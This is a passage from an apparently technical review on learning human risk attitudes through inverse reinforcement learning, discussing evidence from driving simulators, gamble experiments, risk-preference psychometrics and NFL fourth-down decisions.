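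The risk-sensitive model did clearly worse in four segments. In two of them, it predicted that the driver would brake about one manoeuvre earlier than they did. In the other two, it predicted gentler acceleration or braking than the driver chose. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting and to an envelope that more data would have narrowed. They add that the errors mattered little because the cars were five or six lengths apart at the time. At one moment when the gap was below four lengths, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model favoured trajectories that would have reduced the gap further. This result is encouraging for safety, but it comes from only one moment with one driver.

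Another driver's envelope gave braking a very low probability and left the probability of acceleration largely unconstrained. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's gap and speed 13 to 14 per cent better. Singh and colleagues explain that uncertainty about acceleration led the driver to brake early to keep a safe distance. This explanation is hard to follow, because the gap widens when the leader accelerates, so a driver worried about that would have reason to stay closer.

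The third driver followed at about three car lengths, and the envelope was small and close to the true probabilities. The two models predicted the gap and the speed about equally well, as expected for a risk-neutral driver.

### Results for all ten

The table summarises the improvement of the risk-sensitive model over the risk-neutral one for all ten participants.

| What the models predicted | Average improvement | Range | Drivers for whom the risk-neutral model was better |
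|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the leader | 10.6% | 2.6% to 22.0% | 0 |
| Speed relative to the leader | 11.4% | −0.3% to 23.1% | 1 |
| Sideways position | 11.0% | −2.7% to 22.2% | 1 |
| Sideways speed | 9.8% | −3.0% to 22.9% | 1 |

The risk-sensitive model did better for all ten drivers, which would happen only about once in 1,000 experiments if the two models were equally good. The extra parameters in the risk envelope cannot explain this by themselves, since the models were tested on driving that the learner had not seen.

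It is less clear that the improvement comes from risk attitude. Singh and colleagues say that the sideways gains matter less, because the danger in the game came mainly from the leader's speeding up and slowing down. But in percentage terms the sideways gains are as large as the others. The near risk-neutral driver provides a check, because this driver's envelope is so close to the true probabilities that the two models should make nearly the same predictions. They did for the gap and the speed, but the risk-sensitive model still predicted sideways position 12 per cent better and sideways speed 14 per cent better. The fitted cost weights may account for this, or small differences in how the envelope treats lane changes. An improvement of this size is therefore not by itself a sign that a driver is risk-averse.

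An earlier version of the game gave more mixed results. Majumdar and colleagues had ten participants steer with a joystick while a bar on the screen counted down to the leader's next change of speed. Using the half-space cuts, the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap better than the risk-neutral model for eight of the ten. For one of the other two, its error was 11.6, against 5.6 for the risk-neutral model, because the inferred envelope included almost every possible distribution. Largely because of this driver, the risk-sensitive model's average error over all ten was only slightly lower, at 5.85 against 5.96. Chen and colleagues cite this envelope and the cautious driver's envelope in the later study as cases where the demonstrations had not narrowed the possibilities enough.

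### Can cost weights explain the caution?

Singh and colleagues reject the idea that the cautious drivers simply had different priorities and that a risk-neutral model with the right cost weights would describe them just as well. They compare the weights that the two models inferred for the first two drivers described above.

| Feature | Most cautious driver: risk-sensitive | Most cautious driver: risk-neutral | Driver unsure about acceleration: risk-sensitive | Driver unsure about acceleration: risk-neutral |
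|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Too far behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Different speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the most cautious driver, the two models learned similar cost weights, but the risk-sensitive model predicted much better. Most of the gain must therefore come from the risk envelope. For the other driver, the risk-neutral model learned very different weights and still predicted worse. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs cannot replace a model of risk.

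This is good evidence about these six features, but a weaker argument against cost functions in general. Both features for the gap are zero at 2.5 metres, where the cars almost touch, and the penalty for being too far behind grows with every metre beyond that. So no choice of weights can represent a driver who simply likes more room, perhaps because an instructor taught them to stay two seconds behind the car in front. A risk-neutral model with the preferred gap as an extra parameter could represent that driver, but Singh and colleagues did not test one. Such a model would also predict braking whenever the gap fell well below six car lengths, the behaviour that the risk-sensitive model predicted so well.

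The fitted costs are also strange. Under the published formulas and the risk-sensitive weights, the most cautious driver incurs a cost of 0.37 per time step when 25 metres behind, but only 0.17 when both cars are in exactly the same place. The model therefore does not penalise a crash heavily, and it gives the driver no obvious reason to stay 25 metres back. The test did not reveal this problem because every prediction started from the actual gap and covered only the next 1.5 seconds. A model can do well on this test without being able to reproduce the driver's usual distance over a whole minute.

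The leader's probabilities were the same in training and testing, so the experiment cannot distinguish caution about the leader braking from a simple preference for a large gap. A stronger test would change those probabilities. If the leader braked only one time in fifty, and the driver knew it, a cautious driver should move closer, while one who just liked a large gap should stay where they were.

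### Caution or a mistaken belief

Since an envelope reflects beliefs as well as caution, some of these drivers may have been wrong about the leader. In the most cautious driver's envelope, the probability of braking is at least 0.5, which excludes the true value of 0.3. The envelope of a driver who knew the probabilities and minimised CVaR would include 0.3. Assuming the fit is accurate, the most cautious driver acted as though braking was more common than it was, even in situations where braking would have been harmless. The driver who gave braking a very low probability seems to have made the opposite mistake.

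An unusual sample is unlikely to explain either error. A leader that brakes with probability 0.3 will usually brake in 23 to 37 per cent of 40 manoeuvres. But people driving an unfamiliar simulator are not counting manoeuvres, and a sudden stop is easier to remember than a second and a half of steady driving.

The comparison with the risk-neutral model does not show that the drivers were risk-averse. That model had to use probabilities that the participants never knew, which may explain some of its disadvantage. A fairer comparison would use a model that minimises average cost under one set of probabilities that the learner estimates for each driver. If this model predicted as well as the envelope did, mistaken beliefs would be enough to explain the results. Asking participants afterwards how often they thought the leader had braked would also have helped.

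Drivers can misjudge the size of a danger as well as its probability. In the joystick game, one very cautious participant dropped back even further before each change than the risk-sensitive model predicted. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the participant, who had rarely seen the leader slow down, may have overestimated how much it would slow. Their model assumed that every participant knew the exact amount. They propose adding imaginary manoeuvres, such as a harder slowdown, to the learner's list, so that the envelope can include outcomes that exist only in the driver's mind.

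### What a minute in a simulator leaves out

Participants were told to follow as closely as possible, and a crash in the simulator hurt nobody, so the experiment may understate how cautious the same people are on a real road. Drivers who seem risk-neutral in the simulator may not be when a crash could injure someone. Singh and colleagues also chose the features and their scales by hand, and different choices could have led to different envelopes.

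The model could also predict only the typical trajectories it had found in each participant's training data. If a participant never made an emergency stop during training, the model could not predict one later, however cautious the inferred envelope was.

The leader's rarest manoeuvre in this game was a lane change, which happened one time in ten. In the joystick game, the leader slowed down with a probability of only 0.025, so a training sample of thirty manoeuvres had a 47 per cent chance of including no slowdown. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turned the game into a benchmark for artificial drivers and added an emergency brake with a probability of 0.002. A minute of driving behind this leader would include an emergency brake less than 8 per cent of the time. The benchmark's most successful agent learned to keep a safer distance by practising with far more emergency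 braking than the leader would normally do, which a learner that only watches people cannot arrange for them.

### Larger samples and real traffic

Later studies have used more drivers and real roads, but mostly with simpler descriptions of risk attitude than an envelope.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, fitted cumulative prospect theory to 67 encounters at a real roundabout, where an arriving driver decided whether to go ahead of a car already on it. They first learned a utility function by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, then estimated how drivers distort probabilities. The probability-weighting exponent was 0.67, which implies that the drivers overweighted small probabilities and is close to the values Tversky and Kahneman found with gambles. The model predicted 95 per cent of decisions correctly,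 compared with 82 per cent for a rule based on which car would arrive first.

These results provide limited evidence about drivers' attitudes to risk. The two percentages match 21 and 18 correct answers out of 22, so the difference may be only three decisions. Sun and colleagues could not observe the probability that the other car would yield, so they assumed a formula based on arrival times. The fitted probability weighting may partly correct errors in that formula. The researchers treated every outcome as a gain, so they could not measure loss aversion, and they did not test their model without probability weighting. As printed, the model's formula also applies the weight for the other car yielding to the outcome in which it does not yield.

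The largest set of individual estimates comes from Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*. He used recordings of 32 people who drove in a simulator with and without a phone conversation, and of 396 pairs of cars on Interstate 80 in California. His model adds a term to a standard car-following model for moments when driving becomes demanding. The term limits acceleration to

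a × [1 − (vT/s)^γ/(1 − δ)],

where a is the driver's maximum acceleration, v the speed, s the gap, T the preferred time gap and γ how abruptly the driver reacts. The parameter δ is risk sensitivity. It lies between 0 and 1, and a driver with a larger δ slows down sooner.

On drives set aside for validation, the extra term reduced the error in the predicted gap from 3.6 to 2.6 metres in normal simulator driving, from 3.2 to 2.3 metres with the phone, and from 5.3 to 4.8 metres on the interstate. The error fell by about 10 per cent in real traffic, compared with 28 per cent in the simulator.

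δ may not measure a stable attitude. Its average was 0.59 or 0.60 in all three datasets, but individual values covered nearly the whole range that Kashifi allowed, from 0 to 0.9. He describes a driver with a δ of 0.63 as risk-averse and one with 0.51 as risk-taking, but this difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.3. In the new term, T and δ appear only in the combination T^γ/(1 − δ), so when this term governs the driving, a driver who prefers a long gap cannot be distinguished from one who is sensitive to risk. Driving in other conditions can separate them, since T also appears in the rest of the model. But on the interstate, adding δ reduced the average T from 2.06 to 1.65 seconds, which suggests that δ explains some of the behavior previously attributed to a preferred gap. Kashifi warns that the model may have too many parameters for short or noisy recordings.

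δ also has nothing to do with probabilities, because the model contains no uncertain outcomes. The same is true of *HAD-Gen* (2025), which sorts drivers into cautious, normal and aggressive groups by how much of their driving is high-risk, and then learns separate cost weights for each group. The aggressive group's weights favour shorter time gaps. This puts the whole difference between drivers into the weights, which is the approach that Singh and colleagues argue is inadequate. It may be enough for generating varied traffic in a simulation, but it leaves open how an aggressive driver would respond if the danger changed.

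In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022) do use a proper risk measure, the entropic risk (1/θ) log E[exp(θ × cost)], in which a positive θ means risk aversion. They score how aggressively a person drives, based on behaviour such as speeding and overtaking, and convert the score into θ. They found the conversion by scoring simulated cars with known values of θ. In a user study, 26 of 27 people could tell which of two simulated cars was the aggressive one. Different values of θ therefore produce recognisable driving styles, but the method would give the same θ to a person who speeds because they are late and a person who speeds because they enjoy the risk.

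Caution may also appear in how quickly people react. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) models a driver as gathering evidence of danger until it reaches a threshold and triggers an evasive manoeuvre. In cut-ins, rear-end hazards and lane changes, drivers with high risk sensitivity gathered evidence faster and had lower thresholds, so they acted sooner. An envelope model has no parameter for this, so it would have to represent a quick reaction as a difference in costs or probabilities. A driver's behaviour may also change over time. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) found it useful to adjust the threshold for risky driving over time and for each driver, so one minute of driving may not show how a person usually drives.

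Researchers need to measure perception in some other way to separate it from attitude. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses people's ratings of how risky short clips of automated driving felt to infer how the feeling rose and fell during each clip. In a separate simulator study with 25 people who gave continuous ratings, the inferred curves had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10. Combined with driving data, such ratings could help show whether someone who hangs back sees more danger than others or tolerates less of it.

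*Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) presents RAID, a large collection of real driving scenes that includes drivers' responses and whether nearby pedestrians were paying attention. It treats a voluntary response, such as slowing down, as a sign that the driver perceived a risk. This lets researchers study perception on ordinary roads without asking anyone for ratings. But a driver who notices a danger and accepts it may not respond, and would then look the same as one who never noticed.

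## Experiments: choices between gambles

It is easier to separate people's attitudes to risk from their beliefs with gambles than with driving, because the experimenter can tell people the payoffs and probabilities. Kwon and colleagues used choices between gambles to test whether a robot predicts people better with cumulative prospect theory than with the noisily rational model.

### A yellow light and a tower of cups

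Their first survey asked 30 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site, to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. A driver who accelerated would pay a $500 ticket if the light turned red. A driver who stopped would return the car late and pay a different fine. A self-driving car waiting to turn left would need to predict whether an oncoming driver will accelerate or stop.

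The light turned red either 95 per cent or 5 per cent of the time. Kwon and colleagues also varied how much people knew about these odds and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to answer. In every version, most people stopped. Stopping was the better choice on average at 95 per cent but not at 5 per cent, where the fine for accelerating averaged only $25. People seem to have understood the task, since they picked the better option 93 per cent of the time when it was far better than the other. Kwon and colleagues call the extra caution suboptimal, but that doesn't settle whether it was an error.

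Prospect theory can explain this result. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a 5 per cent chance of losing $500 is as bad as a certain loss of about $41, so a driver with those parameters would stop whenever the late fine was below about $41.

In the second task, people and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower never fell and earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The fifty online participants saw the points in writing but learned how often the towers fell from videos, in which all five stable towers stood and only one of five unstable towers did. A large majority chose the stable tower.

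Kwon and colleagues fitted prospect theory and the noisily rational model to the answers and measured how far each model's predicted choices were from the actual ones, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −5.7 for the traffic light and −8.7 for the online cup task, compared with −3.3 and −1.3 for the noisily rational model. For the traffic light, prospect theory's advantage came from the questions with a 5 per cent chance of red. The two models did about equally well at 95 per cent, where most people made the better choice on average.

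These scores are weaker evidence for prospect theory than they look. The noisily rational model cannot explain a majority for the option with the lower average, as with the driver who takes road A, whereas prospect theory has five more parameters and can match almost any split between two options. Prospect theory also fitted better when Kwon and colleagues simulated drivers who recklessly accelerated when the light nearly always turned red. The scores therefore rule out the noisily rational model more clearly than they support prospect theory's account of why people stop. The reported significance for the cups also seems to come from 30 sets of fitted parameters rather than the 50 participants, so it is weak evidence of how much people vary.

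A laboratory version tested whether better predictions helped in practice. Ten members of the Stanford community practised building towers with the robot ten times, then built one tower with each model controlling it. They built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisily rational model predicted the unstable one, so the robot often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to plan again. When the robot used the prospect theory model, people finished sooner and its arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated this robot as more efficient, although their overall preference for it narrowly missed statistical significance.

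The best test of prediction is in the paper's appendix. Seventeen people played two maze games. Each path had a stated reward, but there was a 5 per cent chance that the player was in a second maze with different rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. Prospect theory again did better. Twelve players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen accepted about 0.9 points to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, although the riskier path was worth slightly more on average. At least ten people must have done both, seeking risk in one case and avoiding it in the other. A learner that uses CVaR cannot represent these people, because CVaR rules out risk-seeking.

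The traffic light and cup tasks involve one-step choices, and in all three tasks the robot knew the payoffs and the probabilities. Kwon and colleagues list both as limitations. They also warn that the extra parameters could make a robot overfit when it has little data.

### What people have already won

Lazzati and Metelli used the questionnaire mentioned earlier to test whether people take past winnings into account. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in an imaginary game with five steps and four levels, with rewards of €0, €30, €100 and €500. Players know all the rules and start on the second level. At each step, they can collect the level's reward and stay there, collect nothing and have a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, or collect double the reward and have a one-in-five chance of falling a level.

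The questionnaire presented the same level and step several times with different amounts already won. Ten of the 15 participants changed their answer depending on this amount. A Markovian policy ignores it, so a model with such a policy will be wrong about at least one answer from each of these people. Fitting the model to their choices will either yield an intermediate level of caution or attribute the changes to random mistakes.

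Many risk-sensitive learners cannot represent how earlier wins or losses affect a person's next choice. If a learner applies a coherent risk measure to the costs still to come, translation invariance means that a fixed amount already won or lost has no effect on the next choice. The same is true of an exponential utility function. Lazzati and Metelli's model does allow earlier wins and losses to affect later choices.

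The count of ten may overstate the effect. Participants never faced exactly the same situation twice, so we can't tell whether a changed answer was a considered response to past winnings or just inconsistency. Asking the same question with different amounts may also have suggested to participants that the amount should matter. All the money was hypothetical.

Lazzati and Metelli also checked whether people's risk attitudes carry over from simple gambles to the game. Each participant answered eight standard-gamble questions, stating what chance of €5,000 would be as good as a sure amount between €10 and €2,000. The answers were used to build a utility curve for each participant. If participants had the same risk attitudes in the game, each one's plan should come close to the highest expected utility possible under their curve.

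On average, participants' plans fell 22 per cent short under their own utility curves, 28 per cent short under a risk-neutral curve and 13 per cent short under a square-root curve that was the same for everyone. Participants' own curves fitted better than the risk-neutral one for ten of the 15, so the gambles did provide some useful information, but the square-root curve fitted better than the personal one for 12. All four curves tested, including a risk-seeking one, fitted two of the participants to within about 1 per cent, so the game revealed almost nothing about those two people's attitudes to risk.

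Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot reliably apply their attitude to single gambles when making decisions over five steps, and that the square-root curve may happen to suit this game and do worse elsewhere. Players need several calculations to work out the value of a chance to climb, and a player who underestimates it will climb too rarely and look risk-averse, even if they are not. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* raises a similar concern that behavioural tasks in general may measure a person's ability to handle unfamiliar choices as well as their attitude to risk.

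### Reading the odds and living with them

In the cup task, a person with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would value the unstable tower as much as a certain 23 points. That person would build it, but most participants did not. One likely reason is that they learned how often the tower fell by watching it fall, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants read the probabilities.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how much this matters. Half of the 100 students read descriptions of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each one to sample its payoffs, as many times as they liked, before making one choice for real money. The table shows four of the six problems. About 25 people answered each version.

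| Sure option | Gamble | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

People who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, as prospect theory describes, while people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. The second row closely resembles the cup task, since both offer a small chance of a large win that is slightly better on average than the sure amount.

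The last row resembles the choice between the two roads. A learner that knew the true odds and assumed the students did too would conclude that most of those who read the odds were risk-averse and most who sampled were risk-seeking. But both groups came from the same university and differed mainly in how they had learned the odds.

Much of the gap comes from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. In the problem with a 10 per cent chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32. Across all six problems, 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Chance alone can produce this skew. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a one-in-ten outcome, the expected number of sightings is two per person, but about 392 people will see it fewer than twice and about 323 will see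 it more than twice.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between choices from description and choices from experience averaged 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on how they defined it. When one option was safe, the gap was about 20 points, and it was larger for rarer outcomes. When both options were risky, it was much smaller, and almost absent under one definition. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of trials.

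Sampling error was the largest cause of the gap, but Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained even when experience matched the stated odds almost exactly. The online cup task had such a match, since one unstable tower in five stood both in the videos and in the task. Rare events don't fully explain the gap either, because *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports that choices from description and experience also differ when the outcomes are equally likely, as with a coin toss.

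A learner could correct for part of this by using the frequencies that the demonstrator has seen. Suppose a driver has taken the risky road seven times. There is a 48 per cent chance that they have never met a blockage, and their travel history would show whether they had. If they still use that road, they may not know about the danger, and a learner that assumes they know the true odds will mistake their ignorance for a willingness to take risks. The correction requires a complete history, including what the driver has heard from other people. It also does not correct the part of the gap that sampling error does not explain.

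The gap also complicates some of the driving results. According to the roundabout model in the previous section, drivers overweight small probabilities about as much as people in gambling experiments do. But drivers mostly learn about other drivers from experience, so one might have expected them to underweight small probabilities instead. This makes the agreement with the laboratory figure less reassuring. People may learn nothing from experience about very rare disasters.

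### Whether there is one attitude to infer

Even if everyone knew the odds, a person could be cautious in one task and bold in another. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. The participants answered questions about their attitudes, such as whether they generally like to take risks, and about habits such as smoking and gambling. They also did behavioural tasks, most of them for money, including lotteries and a game in which each pump of a balloon increases both the prize and the risk that the balloon bursts.

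If all of these measured the same thing, people who took more risks on one should take more on the others. Answers to the attitude questions were moderately correlated with each other, at 0.20 on average. The average correlation among the behavioural tasks was only 0.08, and when people were ranked on each task and their ranks averaged, the spread was almost the same as chance would produce. Behavioural tasks had an average correlation of 0.06 with attitude questions and only 0.03 with habits. In the same year, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues called this kind of disagreement between methods the "risk elicitation puzzle".

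Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a general factor, a single score that summarises what different measures have in common. It accounted for much of the variation in several attitude questions and habits but almost none in the behavioural tasks. Among 109 participants who repeated the measures six months later, the general scores from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.85. People therefore seem to have a fairly stable general attitude to risk, at least as they describe themselves. Hertwig, one of the researchers, said in a statement published by the science news service idw that it seemed clear that the behavioural tasks "don't assess risk preference across situations."

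This is a concern for inverse reinforcement learning, which also infers attitudes from behaviour. Self-reports might look consistent only because people want to seem so. Frey and colleagues reply that self-reports of related traits, such as impulsivity, are better than behavioural tasks at predicting outcomes like drug use and at matching what acquaintances report. They also suggest that people draw on many remembered episodes when they describe themselves, whereas a task captures only a few minutes in an unusual setting. The stakes in the tasks may have been too small to show how people behave when the outcome matters.

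A newer and much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It covered 358 measures and 579,114 people. The table compares the two studies. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| | Attitude questions | Habits | Behavioural tasks |
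|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within the group (Frey and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Average correlation within the group (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Correlations between the three groups were about 0.1 or lower in the newer analysis. Bagaïni and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that behavioural tasks give inconsistent results whether researchers compare raw choices or the parameters of fitted models. This matters because a learner outputs fitted parameters.

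Noisy tasks could correlate weakly even if they measured the same attitude. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how strongly measures correlated. But their averages suggest that noise could matter more. Two tasks with reliabilities of 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above 0.25 even if they measure exactly the same thing, and the average correlation between behavioural tasks was 0.20. By the same rough calculation, noise alone would allow a correlation of up to 0.39 between behavioural tasks and attitude questions, far above what they found. Noise may therefore explain much of the disagreement among tasks in this analysis, but not the disagreement between tasks and self-reports. In the data of Frey and colleagues, the gap between tasks and self-reports also remained after a correction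 for noise.

Even a stable general attitude to risk may not predict particular behaviour well. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* measured how attracted people are to risk in general and in six areas, including health, finance and recreation, and compared this with how often they took risks. The general measure predicted that frequency poorly.

### Taking an attitude to a new task

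Suppose a learner finds that someone is one standard deviation more cautious than average in one lottery task and wants to predict their caution in another. If caution in the two tasks has a correlation of 0.2, the best guess is that the person will be 0.2 standard deviations more cautious than average in the second. With the 0.08 that Frey and colleagues found, the learner would do almost as well by assuming that the person is average for the new task. But that average can change with how people learn the odds, so the learner needs data from the new task or a similar one.

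These correlations compare people with each other across quite different tasks, and none of the studies used inverse reinforcement learning. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one, so a learner trained on hundreds of decisions should get a more reliable estimate than a few gambles provide. Results for similar tasks are more encouraging. Kwon and colleagues predicted people's moves in one maze from their moves in another, and the driving studies predicted a second minute of driving from the first. But when Lazzati and Metelli's participants went from single gambles to a five-step game, their utility curves were much less useful.

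In economics, *VoxEU's Risk attitudes are context specific* advises researchers to measure risk attitude with a procedure as similar as possible to the decision they want to study, and ideally to use at least two procedures to see how much the estimate changes. The designer of a learner could similarly infer the attitude from one task and test its predictions on another before relying on it in a third. If the predictions failed, the designer would still have to find out whether the person's attitude had changed, or only their beliefs about the odds, their reference point or their grasp of the task.

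## Field data: football coaches, insurance buyers and investors

Most of the experiments described so far involved small or imaginary sums. Professional coaches, insurance customers and investors make decisions that affect their careers and savings, and leagues and companies keep long records of those decisions. But researchers can't set the odds in the field, so they have to estimate the odds and guess what people believed they were.

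### A coach's decision on fourth down

In American football, a team tries to move the ball into the end zone at the far end of a 100-yard field. It has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more, and if it fails, the opponent takes over where the ball is. Before the fourth down, the coach can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, or punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponent starts further from scoring. If the team is close enough, the coach can also choose to attempt a field goal, a kick worth three points.

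Going for it on fourth down is usually the riskiest option. In *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation*, Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023) describe a near-universal consensus that National Football League (NFL) coaches have done it too rarely. In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead assumed that the coaches were choosing well by their own standards, and looked for the risk attitude that best explains their decisions in the 2014 to 2022 seasons.

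In their model, a coach chooses the action with the highest τ-quantile of future value. Future value is the points scored on the next play plus the expected point difference over the rest of the game, assuming both teams then play like an average team. A coach with τ = 0.3 judges each option by the value it falls below about 30 per cent of the time, so a lower τ means more caution. This is the value-at-risk criterion applied to points instead of costs. In one example, with four yards to gain at the 38-yard line, punting is best at low values of τ, a field goal at higher ones and going for it at the highest.

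Sandholtz and colleagues fit τ as follows:

1. Count how often each action in each situation led to each possible next situation. A situation consists of the down, the yards still needed and the position on the field to within ten yards.
2. Calculate the future value of each next situation.
3. For each τ, find the quantile for every action, and smooth the results so that an action's value never rises as the team gets further from the end zone or needs more yards.
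4. Choose the τ whose recommendations differ from the fewest actual decisions.

They repeated the fit on 200 resampled sets of games to measure its uncertainty. They applied the quantile only to the next situation, because applying it to the whole game's total would assume that a coach is equally cautious on every later play.

The model has one τ for each half of the field. Sandholtz and colleagues could not usefully divide the field further. With three groups of situations, one group could hold those where coaches usually punt, another those where they usually kick a field goal, and the third the rest. No other division would fit better, and many would fit equally well. A learner that lets caution vary this freely can explain almost any behaviour, so it learns little from what it observes.

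### What the fitted quantiles mean

Suppose that going for it either succeeds or fails, and that a punt is worth more than failure but less than success. A coach who maximises the τ-quantile of value then goes for it whenever the chance of failure is below τ, no matter how much success or failure is worth. A risk-neutral coach also takes both values into account.

The difference matters because the stakes depend on field position. Baumer and colleagues reproduce a 1971 table of the average points a team can expect from a first down at different distances from the end zone. The example below uses those figures and assumes that a punt leaves the opponent 75 yards from scoring in the first case and 85 in the second.

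| | 65 yards from the end zone | 35 yards from the end zone |
|---|---|---|
| Value if going for it succeeds | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Value if it fails | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| Value of a punt | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of success that makes going for it worthwhile on average | 72% | 38% |
| τ at which a coach would use the same cut-off | 0.28 | 0.62 |

A risk-neutral coach would therefore look cautious in the team's own half and bold in the opponent's half. Because τ = 0.5 does not mark risk neutrality, a fitted τ has to be compared with the τ that fits a risk-neutral policy in the same part of the field.

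Sandholtz and colleagues made this comparison and fitted τ to the recommendations of the 4th Down Bot, a public model that maximises the chance of winning. Coaches' decisions generally fitted low quantiles. In their own half, no coach had a median τ above that of the risk-neutral policy. In the opponent's half, coaches accepted more risk and differed more from each other. About half of them accepted more risk there than the risk-neutral policy when their chance of winning was at most 20 per cent.

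The bot's fitted τ was also higher in the opponent's half, although the bot has the same objective everywhere. This surprised Sandholtz and colleagues, who suggest that biased data or the structure of the bot's model may explain it. The quantile criterion may also contribute, since the example above shows the same pattern without any change in attitude. The finding that coaches take more risks in the opponent's half therefore only partly reflects their attitudes. The gap between coaches and the two benchmarks within the same half is better evidence of caution.

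Coaches also became bolder late in games they were losing. When the chance of winning was below 20 per cent, their τ was much higher in the fourth quarter than in the first three, and in the most desperate situations in the opponent's half they were as bold as the bot. This may not be a change in risk attitude either, because a coach who cares only about winning has good reason to gamble with points when behind. A team that is seven points behind with two minutes left loses whether it finishes seven points behind or fourteen. A learner that uses points as the reward will infer that the coach is risk-seeking.

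Coaches with a higher τ gained slightly more on fourth down. After accounting for team strength and which half of the field the play was in, an increase of 0.1 in τ was associated with about 0.08 more points per fourth down. But the three variables together explained only 6 per cent of the variation.

### Rising boldness

Coaches' fitted tolerance for risk rose between 2014 and 2022, especially in the opponent's half, and teams have since gone for it on fourth down even more often. According to PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier.

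Baumer and colleagues attribute the change directly to statistical research that found teams were too conservative. If they are right, many coaches may have changed their beliefs about the odds rather than their attitude to risk. A coach who used to think a one-yard attempt succeeds half the time, and now knows it succeeds about two thirds of the time, will go for it more often even if his tolerance for failure stays the same. Sandholtz and colleagues calculate τ from the actual frequencies, so their model treats the whole change as a change in risk tolerance.

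Coaches' beliefs can also change during a game. *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* found that earlier fourth-down failures in the same game influenced NFL coaches more than successes did. A coach who gives too much weight to one failed attempt will look more cautious for the rest of the game.

### Where caution stops being visible

Punting on every fourth down is the most cautious thing a coach can do. If even the easiest fourth-down attempt fails one time in five, then under the simple rule above, coaches with τ at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.001 would all punt every time, and watching more games would not tell them apart. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, found a real failure rate close to this, with teams needing only inches converting about 79 per cent of the time.

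Sandholtz and colleagues found that the best policy hardly changes when τ is below 0.2 or above 0.8, so they searched only between those values. If a coach's estimate reaches either limit, the uncertainty extends to 0 or 1. Many values within the range also fit equally well, because in each half a coach has only two realistic options and about fifty types of situation. The researchers report the median of those values.

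What we can learn about a coach who always punts is limited by the choices the coach faced, not by the statistical method. Learning more would require observing decisions in which going for it was less likely to fail.

### Could a risk-neutral coach look cautious?

The fitted quantiles depend on estimated chances of success, and those estimates come mostly from teams that chose to go for it. Official records also round the distance to whole yards, so "fourth and one" covers distances from an inch to almost two yards. Lopez used tracking chips to measure the actual distances and found that teams that went for it on fourth and one typically needed 0.70 yards, while those that kicked needed 0.98. At the long end of the fourth-and-one range, teams converted only about 55 per cent of attempts.

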